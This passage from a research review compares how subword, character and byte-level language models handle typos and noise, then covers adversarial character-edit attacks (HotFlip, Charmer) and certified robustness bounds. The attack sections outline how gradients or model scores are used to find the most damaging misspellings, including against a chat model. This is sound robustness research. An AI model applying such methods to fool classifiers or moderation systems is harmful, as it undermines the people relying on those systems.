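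Across 4,160 examples, models were more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the noise had broken the text into more fragments. This held when Zhu and colleagues accounted for the added length. But text with more fragments usually also has more misspelled words, so the correlation doesn't show which of the two causes the errors.

In a controlled comparison, Llama-3.1-8B attempted 500 problems in versions of equal length. It solved 66.2% with harmless padding and 64.2% with keyboard errors, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It solved 68.2% with swapped letters, which caused about as much fragmentation as the keyboard errors. These results are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the same amount of noise lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points for keyboard errors and 28 points for swaps.

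Another of their tests shows more clearly that greater fragmentation need not mean more wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B solved 95% of 100 clean problems. It solved 93% when a fifth of the words contained OCR-style errors, but only 79% when a tenth of the words had swapped letters, although the swaps caused less than a third as much fragmentation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the OCR errors did less harm because they produced fragments more familiar to the model.

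Another reason may be that a swap can turn 16 into 61, a normal number that gives the wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues found that numbers mattered most. When swapped letters or digits affected a number in a GSM8K problem, a right answer became wrong 77% of the time, against 33% otherwise. Once they took this into account, the share of corrupted tokens no longer predicted errors. Dividing the text differently, whether into tokens or bytes, can't show a model that 61 was originally 16.

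They also compared typos in the relevant part of a problem with typos in an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Typos in the relevant part lowered the score by 21.0 points, and those in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5. So the effect of a typo depends heavily on whether the word is needed to solve the problem.

### How large each share is

The figures from Zhuo and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from the changed segmentation. Typos in 30% of the words lowered Qwen3-30B's score by 45.9 points, while splitting the whole correct text into single characters lowered it by 2.7 points, about 6% as much. For Llama-3.1-70B, the losses were 31.1 and 5.3 points, or 17% as much. Segmentation probably explains even less of the loss from typos, because the typos affected fewer than a third of the words. With one edit per word instead of four, however, the wrong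 letters would do less damage, and segmentation might explain a larger share.

This estimate leaves out any harm that occurs only when the segmentation and the spelling are both wrong. A model may recognise a correctly spelled word from odd fragments, or a misspelled word from its single letters, and still fail on odd fragments of a misspelled word. The experiment with the inserted A's suggests that this happens. A byte-level model could avoid this harm, which may be why CANINE's advantage, at up to 36% of the loss, is larger than expected from the tests on correct text.

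For strong instruction-tuned models reading English, missing or unfamiliar spelling therefore seems to cause most of the damage, and changed token boundaries alone probably cause less than a fifth. That share is larger for weaker models and for some other languages. On GSM8K, splitting correctly spelled English text into tokens at random points lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 73.9% to 50.8%, a loss of almost a third.

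## Noise tests of models that read every byte

If wrong letters cause most of the damage, a model that reads bytes should cope somewhat better with noisy text than a subword model but still lose a good deal of accuracy. Most tests since 2017 have found that byte models do cope better, but the size of the advantage varies widely across all the tests, from nothing to a factor of about 2,000.

### Translation systems, 2017 to 2019

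Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, found that character-level translation had a great deal of trouble with misspelled words. The approach was new and promising at the time, partly because it handled rare words without trouble. They compared three systems trained on clean text: char2char, which reads and writes single characters; Nematus, which uses BPE; and charCNN, which works with whole words but computes each input word's vector from its letters.

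The natural noise consisted of real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' writing. Every word with a recorded mistake was replaced by one, which changed 40% of the words in the German test. The artificial noise changed almost every word. The scores below are for German-to-English translation in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

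| Test text | char2char (characters) | Nematus (subwords) | charCNN (words from letters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30.0 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| Natural mistakes | 12.7 | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| Two letters swapped in each longer word | 5.7 | 3.4 | 9.3 |
| One wrong key in each word | 3.0 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| All letters of each word shuffled | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The character-level system kept 42% of its score under natural mistakes and the subword system 31%. That is an advantage, but a translation with a score of 12.7 is not much use to anyone. From Czech, the subword system even stayed slightly ahead, with 11.9 against 11.4, because it had started from a higher score. (charCNN did best in German, but it was also the only one of the three trained on the TED talks from which the test sentences came.)

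The systems also failed in different ways on a German passage with scrambled words, which a native speaker translated without difficulty. Nematus copied most of the words into its output untranslated. The character-level system wrote a fluent English sentence about Cambridge that repeated itself and had little to do with the original. The second failure is arguably worse for a reader who knows no German, because they couldn't tell from the output that the translation was wrong.

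These systems did poorly on noisy text partly because their training data contained no typos. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that adding artificial errors to the training text recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the lost BLEU score. On German text with the most natural noise, the score rose from 12.5 to 23.3. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a collection of Reddit comments.

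### ByT5, 2021

The result that did most for the reputation of byte-level models came from Google. Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021), in *ByT5*, took mT5, a subword model for over 100 languages, and changed it as little as they could to make it read bytes. Their noise tests compared versions with 1.23 billion parameters each, using five kinds of noise:

- Drop: each character has a 10% chance of disappearing.
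- Repetitions: each character has a 20% chance of gaining one to three copies of itself.
- Antspeak: every character becomes a capital with spaces around it, so “an owl” turns into “A N O W L”.
- Uppercase: every character becomes a capital.
- Random case: each character becomes a capital or a small letter at random.

These rates are high. At 10%, a ten-letter word has a 65% chance of losing at least one letter.

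Xue and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. In XNLI, the model judges whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training examples for this task were only in English, but the test also covered other languages. In TyDiQA-GoldP, the model writes an answer to a question about a passage, and F1 measures how much that answer overlaps with the correct one. In one setting, Xue and colleagues added noise to both the training examples and the test. In the other, which they tried only on XNLI, they added it to the test alone. The table shows how many points each model lost compared with clean text.

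| Noise | XNLI, noise in training: mT5 / ByT5 | TyDiQA, noise in training: mT5 / ByT5 | XNLI, noise only in test: mT5 / ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 10.2 / 8.2 | 24.0 / 19.5 | 18.3 / 11.4 |
| Repetitions | 8.5 / 4.1 | 9.5 / 3.0 | 12.3 / 5.9 |
| Antspeak | 32.0 / 8.7 | 27.7 / 4.8 | 34.4 / 24.4 |
| Uppercase | 7.0 / 1.5 | 8.0 / 0.5 | 8.1 / 1.7 |
| Random case | 25.7 / 1.5 | 14.3 / 0.2 | 19.2 / 5.9 |

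Noise lowered ByT5's scores less than mT5's in all fifteen comparisons. On clean text, ByT5 scored slightly lower than mT5 on XNLI (79.7% against 81.1%) and slightly higher on TyDiQA (87.7 against 85.3), so a lower starting point doesn't explain its smaller losses. When letters were missing from the test text but not the training text, ByT5 answered 68.3% of the XNLI questions correctly and mT5 answered 62.8%.

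ByT5's advantage over mT5 depends heavily on the type of noise. When the training text contained random capitals, ByT5's performance barely dropped, while mT5's dropped a lot. When the training text had missing letters, ByT5's performance dropped about four-fifths as much as mT5's. This makes sense because random capitals leave every letter recognisable. A byte-level model can read English text as before once it learns to treat 26 capitals like their lowercase forms. A subword model splits the altered words into different tokens, so it must learn that a great many odd fragments stand for ordinary words. Missing letters remove information that neither type of model can recover through its choice of input unit.

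Training on the noise helped ByT5 far more than mT5 for two of the five kinds of noise. On antspeak, it cut ByT5's XNLI loss from 24.4 points to 8.7, but mT5's only from 34.4 to 32.0. On random case, it cut ByT5's loss from 5.9 points to 1.5 but increased mT5's. On the other three kinds, mT5's loss fell by more points than ByT5's but remained larger.

Xue and colleagues conclude that the robustness advantage is general, citing Durrani and colleagues (2019), who found character-level models more robust than subword ones at labelling words by grammar and meaning. But ByT5 and mT5 differ in more than their input. The vocabulary tables take up 42% of mT5's parameters at this size and almost none of ByT5's, so ByT5 has wider layers. It also has 36 layers for processing the input, while mT5 has 24. Xue and colleagues did train an mT5 with 36 of these layers, which scored 0.4 points higher on clean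 XNLI and 1.8 points higher on TyDiQA, but they give no noise results for it. ByT5 was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on only about a quarter as much text as mT5. It isn't clear which model these differences favour overall in the noise tests.

### MambaByte, 2024

*MambaByte* (Wang, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) applied ByT5's noise types to a different kind of network, Mamba, which carries a fixed-size memory through the text. The paper compared a byte-level model with 972 million parameters and a subword model with 1.03 billion, both trained with the same amount of computation.

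Their measure was perplexity. For a text of N words, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(wordᵢ | everything before it) )

A model that always considered 100 words equally likely, one of them the right one, would have a perplexity of 100, and lower scores are better. Wang and colleagues tested the models on PG19, a collection of books published before 1919. On the clean text, the subword model scored 33.9 and the byte-level model 33.0. For the noise test, they divided the books into chunks of 100 words, put noise into every other chunk, and measured perplexity only on the clean chunks in between. The test therefore measures how much garbled text worsens a model's predictions in the clean text that follows, but doesn't directly measure how well the model understood the garbled part.

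| Noise | Rate | Increase, subword Mamba | Increase, MambaByte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 5% | 16.9 | 8.5 |
| Drop | 30% | 213.2 | 31.7 |
| Repetitions | 5% | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Repetitions | 30% | 28.4 | 26.6 |
| Antspeak | all text | 58,300 | 28.3 |
| Uppercase | 5% | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Uppercase | 30% | 18.3 | 5.5 |
| Random case | all text | 20.8 | 7.7 |
| Swapped neighbours | 5% | 29.0 | 9.3 |
| Swapped neighbours | 30% | 630.6 | 28.7 |

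The factor of 2,000 comes from the antspeak test. A model that considered 32,000 words equally likely would have done better than the subword model did. The subword model had probably picked up the pattern and expected the single capital letters to continue, much as the base models tested by Zheng and colleagues answered oddly cut prompts with garbled text. This is a real failure, but it is weak evidence about ordinary typos.

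Perplexity also exaggerates large losses because it is an exponential. Dropping 30% of the letters multiplied the subword model's perplexity by about 7.3 and MambaByte's by about 2.0. On the logarithmic scale that models are trained on, these are increases of 1.99 and 0.67 per word, so the subword model's increase was about three times MambaByte's, not nearly seven times as it appears in the table. With repeated letters, there was hardly any difference between the two models, although ByT5 had lost half as much as mT5 on similar noise.

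The choice of books may matter too. Edited prose from before 1919 contains few typos, so the subword model had little chance to learn what the fragments of misspelled words mean. A model trained on web pages would have seen many such fragments.

### MANTa, 2022

One early test found no advantage for byte-level models on unfamiliar noise. In *MANTa*, Godey, Castagné and colleagues (2022) compared small English versions of three models: the subword model T5, ByT5, and their own MANTa-LM, which reads bytes and merges them into blocks. The models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 task). To add noise, the researchers deleted, replaced or inserted a byte at 5, 10 or 15% of byte positions, chosen at random.

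Godey and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and two models that read bytes on reviews. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, all three did about equally well at every noise level. After fine-tuning on noisy reviews, the two byte models stayed accurate as the noise increased, while T5's accuracy fell quickly.

The tie on unseen noise may slightly understate ByT5's performance. Godey and colleagues trained it for the same time as MANTa-LM, but ByT5 is slower and processed only about a fifth as many sequences. However, MANTa-LM did no better, even without that handicap. The task is also forgiving, because one legible word such as “dreadful” can be enough to get the answer right, whereas in XNLI losing one “not” can reverse the answer.

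The second half of the result resembles ByT5's on antspeak and random case, where the byte-level model also learned to cope with the noise much more readily than the subword model. In another test, on toxic comments written by internet users, a larger MANTa-LM reached 93.2% accuracy and T5 reached 91.5%. There too, the fine-tuning examples contained the same sort of messy writing as the test.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

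In all these comparisons, the models differed in something besides their input units. Altıntaş and colleagues designed TokSuite to remove as many of these other differences as possible. They trained fourteen models from scratch, each with about a billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables. The models share the same network design and were trained on documents from the same collection in the same order. Where two vocabularies share a token, its embedding starts with the same values in both models. One model reads bytes, using ByT5's list of bytes but none of its trained weights. The other thirteen use existing subword tokenizers, such as those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2.

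The training text was 40% English and 15% each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. For the test, Altıntaş and colleagues wrote 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as “The capital of France is”, and had native speakers translate them into the other four languages. They added 64 questions on arithmetic and science. They kept only questions that more than 70% of the models could answer, so that a wrong answer to an altered version would most likely be due to the alteration. Including altered versions, the test has 4,941 items. A model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length in bytes.

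The fourteen models are not equally good on clean questions, so the results are given as a relative accuracy drop:

relative accuracy drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

The byte-level model got 90% of the original English questions right. If it got 81% right after some alteration, the drop would be (0.90 − 0.81) / 0.90 = 0.10, a loss of a tenth of its correct answers. A negative drop means that the alteration raised accuracy.

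The table gives the drops for six of the models and the mean for all fourteen. Noise here includes typos, wrong keys, OCR errors and spacing errors. Comma uses an ordinary BPE tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Original accuracy | Spelling and grammar, English | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Scientific notation | Unicode styling | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
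| Bytes | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Comma | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Mean of all fourteen | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The byte-level model and three subword models each had an average drop of 0.22, compared with a mean of 0.24 across models. The model using TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer with 32,000 tokens learned entirely from English, did clearly best, with an average drop of 0.17.

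TokenMonster looks ahead before choosing a token and is designed to give a word the same tokens in as many situations as possible. For example, it doesn't need separate entries for “hello” with and without a space in front. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains its success, although they haven't tested it separately. If they are right, a subword tokenizer can get much of the benefit people expect from bytes without making every letter a token.

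TokenMonster's model also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, which makes it look slightly more robust. Multiplying each model's original accuracy by the share it kept gives about 63% on altered questions for TokenMonster, 62% for the byte-level model and 67% for XGLM. These figures are rough because the average drop counts every category equally. Still, someone who wants the most correct answers on messy text might well choose XGLM's tokenizer over the other two, which have a reputation for robustness.

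### Where bytes helped

Spelling is the byte-level model's best category. The 0.04 in the table combines spelling and grammar. For English spelling mistakes alone, its drop was 0.06, against a mean of 0.14. The figures were 0.10 and 0.22 in Turkish, and 0.08 and 0.09 in Italian. It also did well with look-alike letters in English (0.06 against 0.11) and with letters repeated for emphasis (0.11 against 0.21).

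Typos are a surprise. In English, where one might expect an easy win, the byte-level model did no better than average:

| Noise | Bytes | Mean of all fourteen |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, English | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Wrong keys, English | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| OCR errors, English | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Deleted characters, English | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Typos, Turkish | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Wrong keys, Turkish | 0.13 | 0.24 |
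| Wrong keys, Chinese | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| OCR errors, Chinese | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Wrong keys, Farsi | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The gains are mostly in Turkish and Chinese, and there is less to gain in English. The Turkish gains are what one would expect from Ghosh and Jyothi's experiments, in which splitting words in unusual ways did more harm in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces.

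### Where they did not

Unicode contains decorative versions of the alphabet, such as letters in circles, which people use to style their posts. On text written in these alphabets, the byte-level model lost 0.53 of its accuracy, equal to the mean drop. This happens because an ordinary p is the single byte 112, while ⓟ is the bytes 226, 147 and 159, and nothing about these three numbers connects them to 112. With circled letters, the model lost 0.73 of its accuracy. A drop of that size takes an original accuracy of 90% down to about 24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

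XGLM's tokenizer had a drop of only 0.11 because it first replaces most decorative characters with plain ones. This also removes the distinction between a superscript ² and a plain 2.

On scientific notation and diagrams, the byte-level model lost 0.29, against a mean loss of 0.28, while the model with the TokenMonster tokenizer lost only 0.10. One diagram showed a methane molecule drawn with letters, dashes and vertical bars. Every model recognised CH4 as methane, but only the models with the Llama and GPT-2 tokenizers recognised the drawing. The drawing may be hard because a model that reads text in a single line has to work out which symbols stand above one another, and reading bytes does not help with that. The byte-level model lost less than the mean on formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language (0.17 against 0.22).

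Invisible characters raised the byte-level model's accuracy by 0.11 in Chinese but lowered it by 0.32 in Farsi, more than the mean drop of 0.24. Farsi uses some invisible characters to control how letters join, so a misplaced one may affect the model as a spelling mistake would.

### How much a difference of 0.02 means

The byte-level model's lead of 0.02 over the mean is small enough to be due to chance in training. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 version three times from different random starting points, and its average drops were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. That spread is wider than the byte-level model's lead. Most of their significance tests are positive, but these compare the finished models and can't show what the byte-level model would have scored if trained again. TokenMonster's lead of 0.07 is harder to attribute to chance.

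All fourteen models trained on about 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text differed because a byte-level token is only one byte. The byte-level model trained on 100 gigabytes of text, TokenMonster's model on 216 and XGLM's on 477. Training on less text may explain part of the byte-level model's lower accuracy on the original questions. It is less certain whether it also affected the model's robustness.

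To check, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the subword models on identical text. Their average drops were 0.23 to 0.25, close to the earlier results. Comma's model trained on 70% more tokens than in the main experiment, and its drop changed from 0.22 to 0.24. So moderate extra training did not make these models more robust. But the check didn't include the byte-level model, which would need about four and a half times as many tokens to train on as much text as the Llama 3.2 version. That is a far larger increase than the check covered.

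Larger models and longer training do seem to help subword models withstand noise. Under English noise, the drop for models using the Llama 3.2 tokenizer fell from 0.20 with 300 million parameters to 0.15 with one billion and 0.09 with seven billion, although Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that model size makes little difference to robustness, as they found in most categories. Commercially developed subword models, trained for much longer, did better still, with drops of 0.01 for Gemma-2-9B and −0.03 for Qwen3-8B. The byte-level model had a larger drop than these two, at 0.14, but the comparison isn't fair because a byte-level model of the same size and training might improve just as much. The results do show that a subword model can learn to ignore this kind of noise.

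These results come from very easy questions. A model can answer "The capital of France is" if it recognises one word, and most items leave the answer options unaltered. With only forty questions per language, one changed answer moves a model's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The test includes no long documents, programming or tasks that require the model to write.

### Why the early advantages were larger

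Differences between the models explain some of it. ByT5 had deeper and wider layers than mT5, and TokSuite removed that sort of difference. But the choice of noise probably explains more. Four of ByT5's noise types have a close counterpart in TokSuite's English questions, and ByT5's losses on unseen noise are easy to convert into relative accuracy drops:

| Noise | mT5 | ByT5 | TokSuite, mean of all fourteen | TokSuite, bytes |
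|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing letters | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repeated letters | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Capitals | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Letters spaced out | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The two experiments agree quite well in the first three rows. Reading bytes removed about a third of the loss from missing letters, about half of that from repeated letters, and more than half of that from capitals. The results differ only for spaced-out letters, where all the models did badly.

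ByT5's advantage therefore mostly holds in a controlled experiment when the noise is the kind ByT5's designers chose. Three of their five noise types change only capitals and spacing and keep every letter. TokSuite's average includes these but also decorative alphabets, missing accents, romanised Chinese and scientific notation, where reading bytes helps little or not at all.

Across TokSuite's four columns for spelling, grammar and noise, in English and the other languages, the byte-level model has an average drop of about 0.11, roughly a quarter smaller than the mean of about 0.14 for all fourteen models. The gap was somewhat larger in the tests by Tao and colleagues, where CANINE, which reads characters, lost about 36% less than the subword models. Comma's BPE tokenizer does as well as bytes on the four TokSuite columns.

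The tests also differ in the amount of noise. Xue and colleagues changed 10%, 20% or more of all characters, and Belinkov and Bisk changed nearly every word, while native speakers wrote realistic mistakes for TokSuite, such as “weak” for “week”. Heavy noise leaves a subword model hardly any familiar tokens, but after one typo in a short question it still has all the other words.

TokSuite also did not include models fine-tuned on noisy text, the condition in which ByT5 had its largest advantages and MANTa its only clear ones. A company that wants to sort misspelled customer messages and has thousands to train on is closer to those earlier experiments than to TokSuite. For that company, reading bytes may avoid more than a quarter of the loss caused by noise, although ByT5 avoided only about a fifth of mT5's loss from missing letters after such training.

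## Edits chosen by an attacker

A noise test shows how a model copes with a typical edit, but an attacker looks for the worst one. Let A(s) be the set of edited versions of a text s that the attacker may use, and let correct(s′) be 1 if the model answers the version s′ correctly and 0 if it does not. The two kinds of accuracy are then

accuracy under noise = average over s of ( mean over s′ in A(s) of correct(s′) )

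accuracy under attack = average over s of ( minimum over s′ in A(s) of correct(s′) )

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) use the second formula to define robustness in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. The minimum is 0 if the model gets even one version wrong.

Even a short text allows many single-character edits. With an alphabet of V characters, a text of n characters allows n deletions, n(V−1) replacements and (n+1)V insertions. These add up to (2n+1)V edits, or roughly 2nV. The sentence “the film was great” has 18 characters including spaces. If the alphabet is the 26 lowercase letters and the space, there are 18 deletions, 468 replacements and 513 insertions, for a total of 999 edits.

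There are also about half a million pairs of edits. If the attacker can use every character in Unicode 18.0, the number of single edits rises to 6.4 million.

### Using gradients to pick a character

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker who has the model's weights can rank all character replacements at once, without trying each one. It writes each character as a list of V numbers, with a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character a with character b changes the number in a's place from 1 to 0 and the number in b's place from 0 to 1.

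The loss, J, is a number that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Its gradient shows how fast J would change if each input number changed slightly. At any given position, the estimated effect of the replacement is therefore

estimated increase in loss = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

If the gradient is 1.5 for b and 0.2 for a, the estimate is the difference, 1.3. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every character at every position, so the attacker only has to find the largest difference. Testing all 468 replacements in the example sentence would take 468 forward passes.

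HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of replacements, because either one shifts all the later letters in the word. To combine several edits, it keeps the ten most promising texts at each step and continues from those.

The target was a classifier that sorts news stories into four subjects. It computes one vector for each word from the word's letters, much like the charCNN translation system. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters but could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. In one story, replacing “mood” with “mooP” changed the classifier's label from World, at 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, at 95%. With such edits, people's median accuracy at the same task fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

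Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained the classifier on edited text and attacked it again with replacements only. The last column below is a rough conversion from their success rates.

| Training | Accuracy on clean text | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.7% | 98.2% | about 2% |
| With random replacements | 91.4% | 95.6% | about 4% |
| With HotFlip's replacements | 92.4% | 69.3% | about 30% |

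Training on random edits gave almost no protection against edits chosen by an attacker. Using the attacker's kind of edits in training helped a good deal and slightly raised accuracy on clean text, but most attacks still worked.

Ebrahimi and colleagues think that character-level models are especially brittle because they compute a separate vector for every possible string, so a misspelled word can get a vector close to that of the wrong word. The vector for “loral”, a misspelling of “local”, was closest to those for “moral” and “coral”. A model with a fixed list of words would have treated “loral” as unknown. This is plausible, but they did not test a subword model under the same attack.

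### Translation

Belinkov and Bisk had found that random edits were enough to ruin character-level translation. For systems that had never met a typo, choosing the edits made little further difference. The difference appeared once a system had learned to cope with random edits, as Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, found with an extended version of HotFlip that makes one edit in every word. These are their BLEU scores from French to English:

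| Training text | Clean test | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 37.5 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Clean and random edits | 34.5 | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| Clean and chosen edits | 37.2 | 32.7 | 31.9 |

The second system would look almost immune in a test with random edits, but it lost more than half its score when an attacker chose the edits. The figure of 13.6 makes this system look somewhat worse than it is, because the researchers added the chosen edits to text that already contained random ones. But the third system did as well as the second on random edits and far better on chosen ones, so training on chosen edits seems better in any case. The results for German and Czech followed the same pattern.

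An attacker can also aim for a particular mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues misspelled the German word “Psychotherapeut” and got the translation system to write “psychopath” instead of “therapist”. In translations from French, they needed an average of 1.9 character changes to remove a chosen word, compared with 7.7 when the changes were random.

Errors of this kind can do serious harm even without an attacker. In 2017, Israel wrongly arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation system confused two words that differ by one character and translated an Arabic phrase for “good morning” as “attack them”.

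### Words, subwords and characters compared

Pruthi and colleagues found that character-level models withstood misspellings less well than word-level models, even though a misspelled word keeps most of its letters. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews, then searched for the most damaging edit. The attacker could swap, drop or add letters, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard, but could not change the first or last letter of a word, or edit short or very common words. For a second edit, the attacker kept the best first one and searched again.

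| Input | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

After one edit, the word model kept 74% of its accuracy, BERT 51% and the character model 46%. People who checked 50 successfully attacked reviews found that 48 still expressed their original opinion.

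Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having more options against a character-level model. Adding one letter inside "doctor" can produce 126 different misspellings. A word-level model replaces nearly all of them with the same "unknown" symbol, so the attacker has in effect one option. A character-level model treats them as 126 different inputs, and one of them may work.

The results for single types of edit support this. An attacker can make only a few swaps in a word but many additions. The extra options made little difference to the word model, whose accuracy was 64.3% under the worst swap and 60.0% under the worst addition. The character model's accuracy was 53.6% under the worst swap and 33.8% under the worst addition.

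This result complicates the case for byte-level models. Reading text as characters keeps each change to the input small, but it also passes every change on to the network. A coarser input may lose an edited word altogether, but editing that word further then has no effect.

Still, the experiment is weaker evidence about today's byte-level models than it appears from the table. The character model was a small network trained on a few thousand reviews, and it was the weakest of the four even on clean text. BERT had already been pretrained on a large amount of general text. The fair comparison is between the character and word models, which had similar networks and the same training data, but word-level models have largely gone out of use. The experiment does not clearly show whether character or subword models resist these edits better.

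*Char2Subword* (2020) reports a result in favour of characters. It adds a module to multilingual BERT that computes the vectors for words and subwords from their characters. On Spanish-English text, an attack called DeepWordBug lowered the ordinary model's score for judging sentiment from 56.1 to 39.3 and the modified model's from 57.7 to 45.3. Many of the successful attacks on the ordinary model hit names, which its tokenizer splits into many pieces. But DeepWordBug picks the most important words and then puts random typos in them, so it benefits less from the character model's many distinct inputs than an attack that also chose the typos would.

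### Attacks that need only the model's scores

HotFlip needs the model's weights, and it cannot compute gradients for single characters through a subword tokenizer. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, developed an attack called Charmer that works on any classifier whose scores the attacker can see. It repeats three steps:

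1. Put a space at each of the 2n+1 places where an edit could go, one at a time, and measure how much the loss rises.
2. Keep the 20 places with the highest loss and try every character there, as well as deletion.
3. Make the most damaging edit. If the model still answers correctly, start again from the edited text.

For a text of n characters and an alphabet of V characters, the first two steps take about (2n+1) + 20(V+1) queries, while an exhaustive search takes (2n+1)(V+1). For the longest text in the news test, which has 844 characters, and an alphabet of 100, that is about 3,700 queries instead of 170,000.

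BERT classified 92.4% of film reviews correctly before the Charmer attack, which changed all of those correct answers with an average of 1.47 edits. On news stories, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time with an average of 3.7 edits. A faster version also changed 95.5% of the correct answers that Llama 2-Chat 7B, a much larger model, gave on film reviews. Spelling correctors stopped the attack only when it was restricted, for example by a ban on changing the first letters of words.

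All of these are subword models, so subword input is no protection either. When the attacker can make enough edits, success rates are so close to 100% that we can't tell which kind of input is safer. Limiting the attacker to one edit is more informative. With that limit, Charmer succeeded against BERT 64% of the time, which left BERT with an accuracy of about 33%. Training BERT on Charmer's own edits lowered the success rate to 20%, but also reduced accuracy on clean text by five points.

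### Proving that no edit works

If an attack fails, a better one may still succeed, and only a proof that covers every edit can rule that out. Suppose a classifier scores each class, and one edit can change the gap between two scores by at most L, called a Lipschitz constant. If the winning class leads every other by more than k × L, then k edits cannot change the answer. For example, if L = 1 and the lead is 2.6, a lead of at least 0.6 remains after two edits, but a third might change the answer.

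Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculated L for small networks that read characters. Such a network slides a window along the text, combines the vectors inside the window using fixed weights, sets negative results to zero, adds up the results and computes a score for each class. L is the product of one factor per step:

L = M(E) × M(K) × ‖w₁ − w₂‖

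M(E) is the most that one edit can change the character vectors. M(K) is the sum of the sizes of the window's weights, because a changed character passes through every position in the window. The last factor is the distance between the two classes' weights in the final layer. A network with several layers of windows has one M(K) for each layer.

Ordinary training makes L far too large for this method to be useful. One such network reached 87% accuracy on film reviews, but its L was about 129 and the method could not prove any of its predictions safe. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divided each step by its own factor during training, which keeps L at 1 or below, but accuracy on those reviews fell to 67%. The next table compares accuracy under Charmer's attack with verified accuracy, the share of texts that were both classified correctly and provably safe.

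| Texts | Clean | One edit: attacked | One edit: verified | Two edits: attacked | Two edits: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories (AG-News) | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake and real news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

The true accuracy against the best possible attacker lies between the attacked and verified figures. For AG-News with one edit allowed, the researchers also tried every possible edit, up to 85,686 per story, and found a true accuracy of 62.1%. The proof therefore covered a little over three-fifths of the stories that were safe from any single edit. The proof took about a hundredth of a second per story, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check.

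The formula may underestimate how much an insertion can change the output, because an inserted character also pushes its neighbours apart inside the window. For example, a long text might alternate between characters with the values 1 and 0, and a window of twelve might have weights that alternate between 1 and −1. Inserting an extra 0 in the middle then lowers the summed output by 15, although the formula's limit, M(E) × M(K), is only 12. With a window of ten, as in the AG-News test, the same insertion changes the output by exactly the permitted 10. The verified figures for insertions probably need another check.

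Under the worst single edit to short film reviews, the character network was 45% accurate and BERT was 33% accurate. Both did worse than a classifier that gives every review the same answer, which would be right about 56% of the time with or without edits.

### Why large models lack such proofs

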